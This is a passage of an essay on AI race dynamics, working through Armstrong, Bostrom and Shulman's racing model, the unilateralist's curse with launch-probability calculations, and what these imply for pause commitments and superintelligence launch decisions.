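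A lot therefore depends on how much competition raises the risk. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

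Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds the same tiny amount of risk in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when se/μ = 1/n, so each team settles on

s = μ/(en),

or on full safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With two bitter rivals and μ at 1, it is 50%. With five, it is 80%.

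The next table uses the paper's formulas to compare different levels of knowledge, with μ at 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak neglects safety because it can't win otherwise, and a leader that sees a rival close behind neglects safety to stay ahead. The risk is smaller when skill matters more. If μ is 4, the risks for two bitter rivals are 0%, 8% and 23%.

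Nobody can measure enmity or μ for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also leaves out governments and binding agreements, which most people who want a pause are asking for. It does show that the inspections a treaty needs have a drawback, since they might let each side see how close the other is. If the treaty then collapsed, the race could resume with both sides better informed and the danger greater than before. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and note that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

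The same argument is central to the politics of a pause. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that even leaders of frontier AI companies are calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Those leaders can consistently ask for a rule that binds everyone while refusing to stop alone, because in the worked example a careful developer gains from such a rule but may do harm by stopping alone.

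Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. This is defensible if Anthropic resembles the careful developer in the first version of the example, because a promise to stop regardless of what rivals do could leave the launch to a less careful developer.

Anthropic's decision to stay in the field is much harder to defend if its presence speeds up everyone else, as in the last version of the example. Every developer that thinks itself more careful than the rest can also make the argument for staying in, and most of them could believe it sincerely and be wrong. A company that took both worries seriously could promise to pause if named rivals also paused and let outsiders check. It would lose nothing if the rivals refused, and they would find it harder to use the company as an excuse for continuing.

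### When everyone means well

The problem would remain even without rivalry. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider actors who care only about the common good but disagree about whether some action would serve it. If any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic decides for everyone. For example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859. The landowner Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

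If each of N actors has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five developers could each launch a superintelligence that is still too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty developers it is 88%. But real developers read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 10%. The real chance is probably in between, and closer to 10% the more their evidence overlaps.

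Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which actors in this position become less willing to act alone. They can first share their evidence. If that fails, each can ask what it would believe if it learned it was the most optimistic of the group. In one version of their model, an action's value is as likely to be negative as positive. An actor who is the only one able to act should then go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If four could act, each should do so only if its estimate is at least 1, which is as large as a typical error.

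The curse also produces mistaken refusals when every actor has a veto. If a launch needed the approval of five governments, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system, the chance of a mistaken refusal would again be 41%. An international ban has the same weakness if one country can defeat it by staying out. Majority voting makes both mistaken launches and mistaken refusals much less likely, because at least three of the five governments would have to be wrong at once, which has a probability of about 0.9%. This supports Häggström's majority without relying on consent, but only if voters are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes.

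*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes a more favourable view of acting alone, and objects that people invoke the curse to stop others from doing things that might cause harm. The objection has some merit, since many useful inventions began with one person whom everyone else thought was wrong. But societies can tolerate such people because their failures are survivable. The curse is worst when nobody can undo the action, and launching superintelligence may be the clearest case.

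Real decision-makers are partly selfish as well as fallible. In the earlier example of Binder's rule, other causes carry a 0.1% yearly risk of existential catastrophe, and humanity should launch once the risk from launching has fallen to about 0.9%. Binder points out that a government is more likely to think about its own survival, and that a war or revolution could end the government without ending humanity. If the government puts that danger at 1% a year, it would launch under the same rule at a risk of about 9%.

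Publishing safety research could then make the world less safe. Suppose a launch would carry a 12% risk today, so even the selfish government waits. If a new technique cut the risk to 6%, that government would launch at once, even though the risk would still be more than six times what humanity should accept. If the technique cut the risk to 0.5% instead, the launch would be acceptable by either standard.
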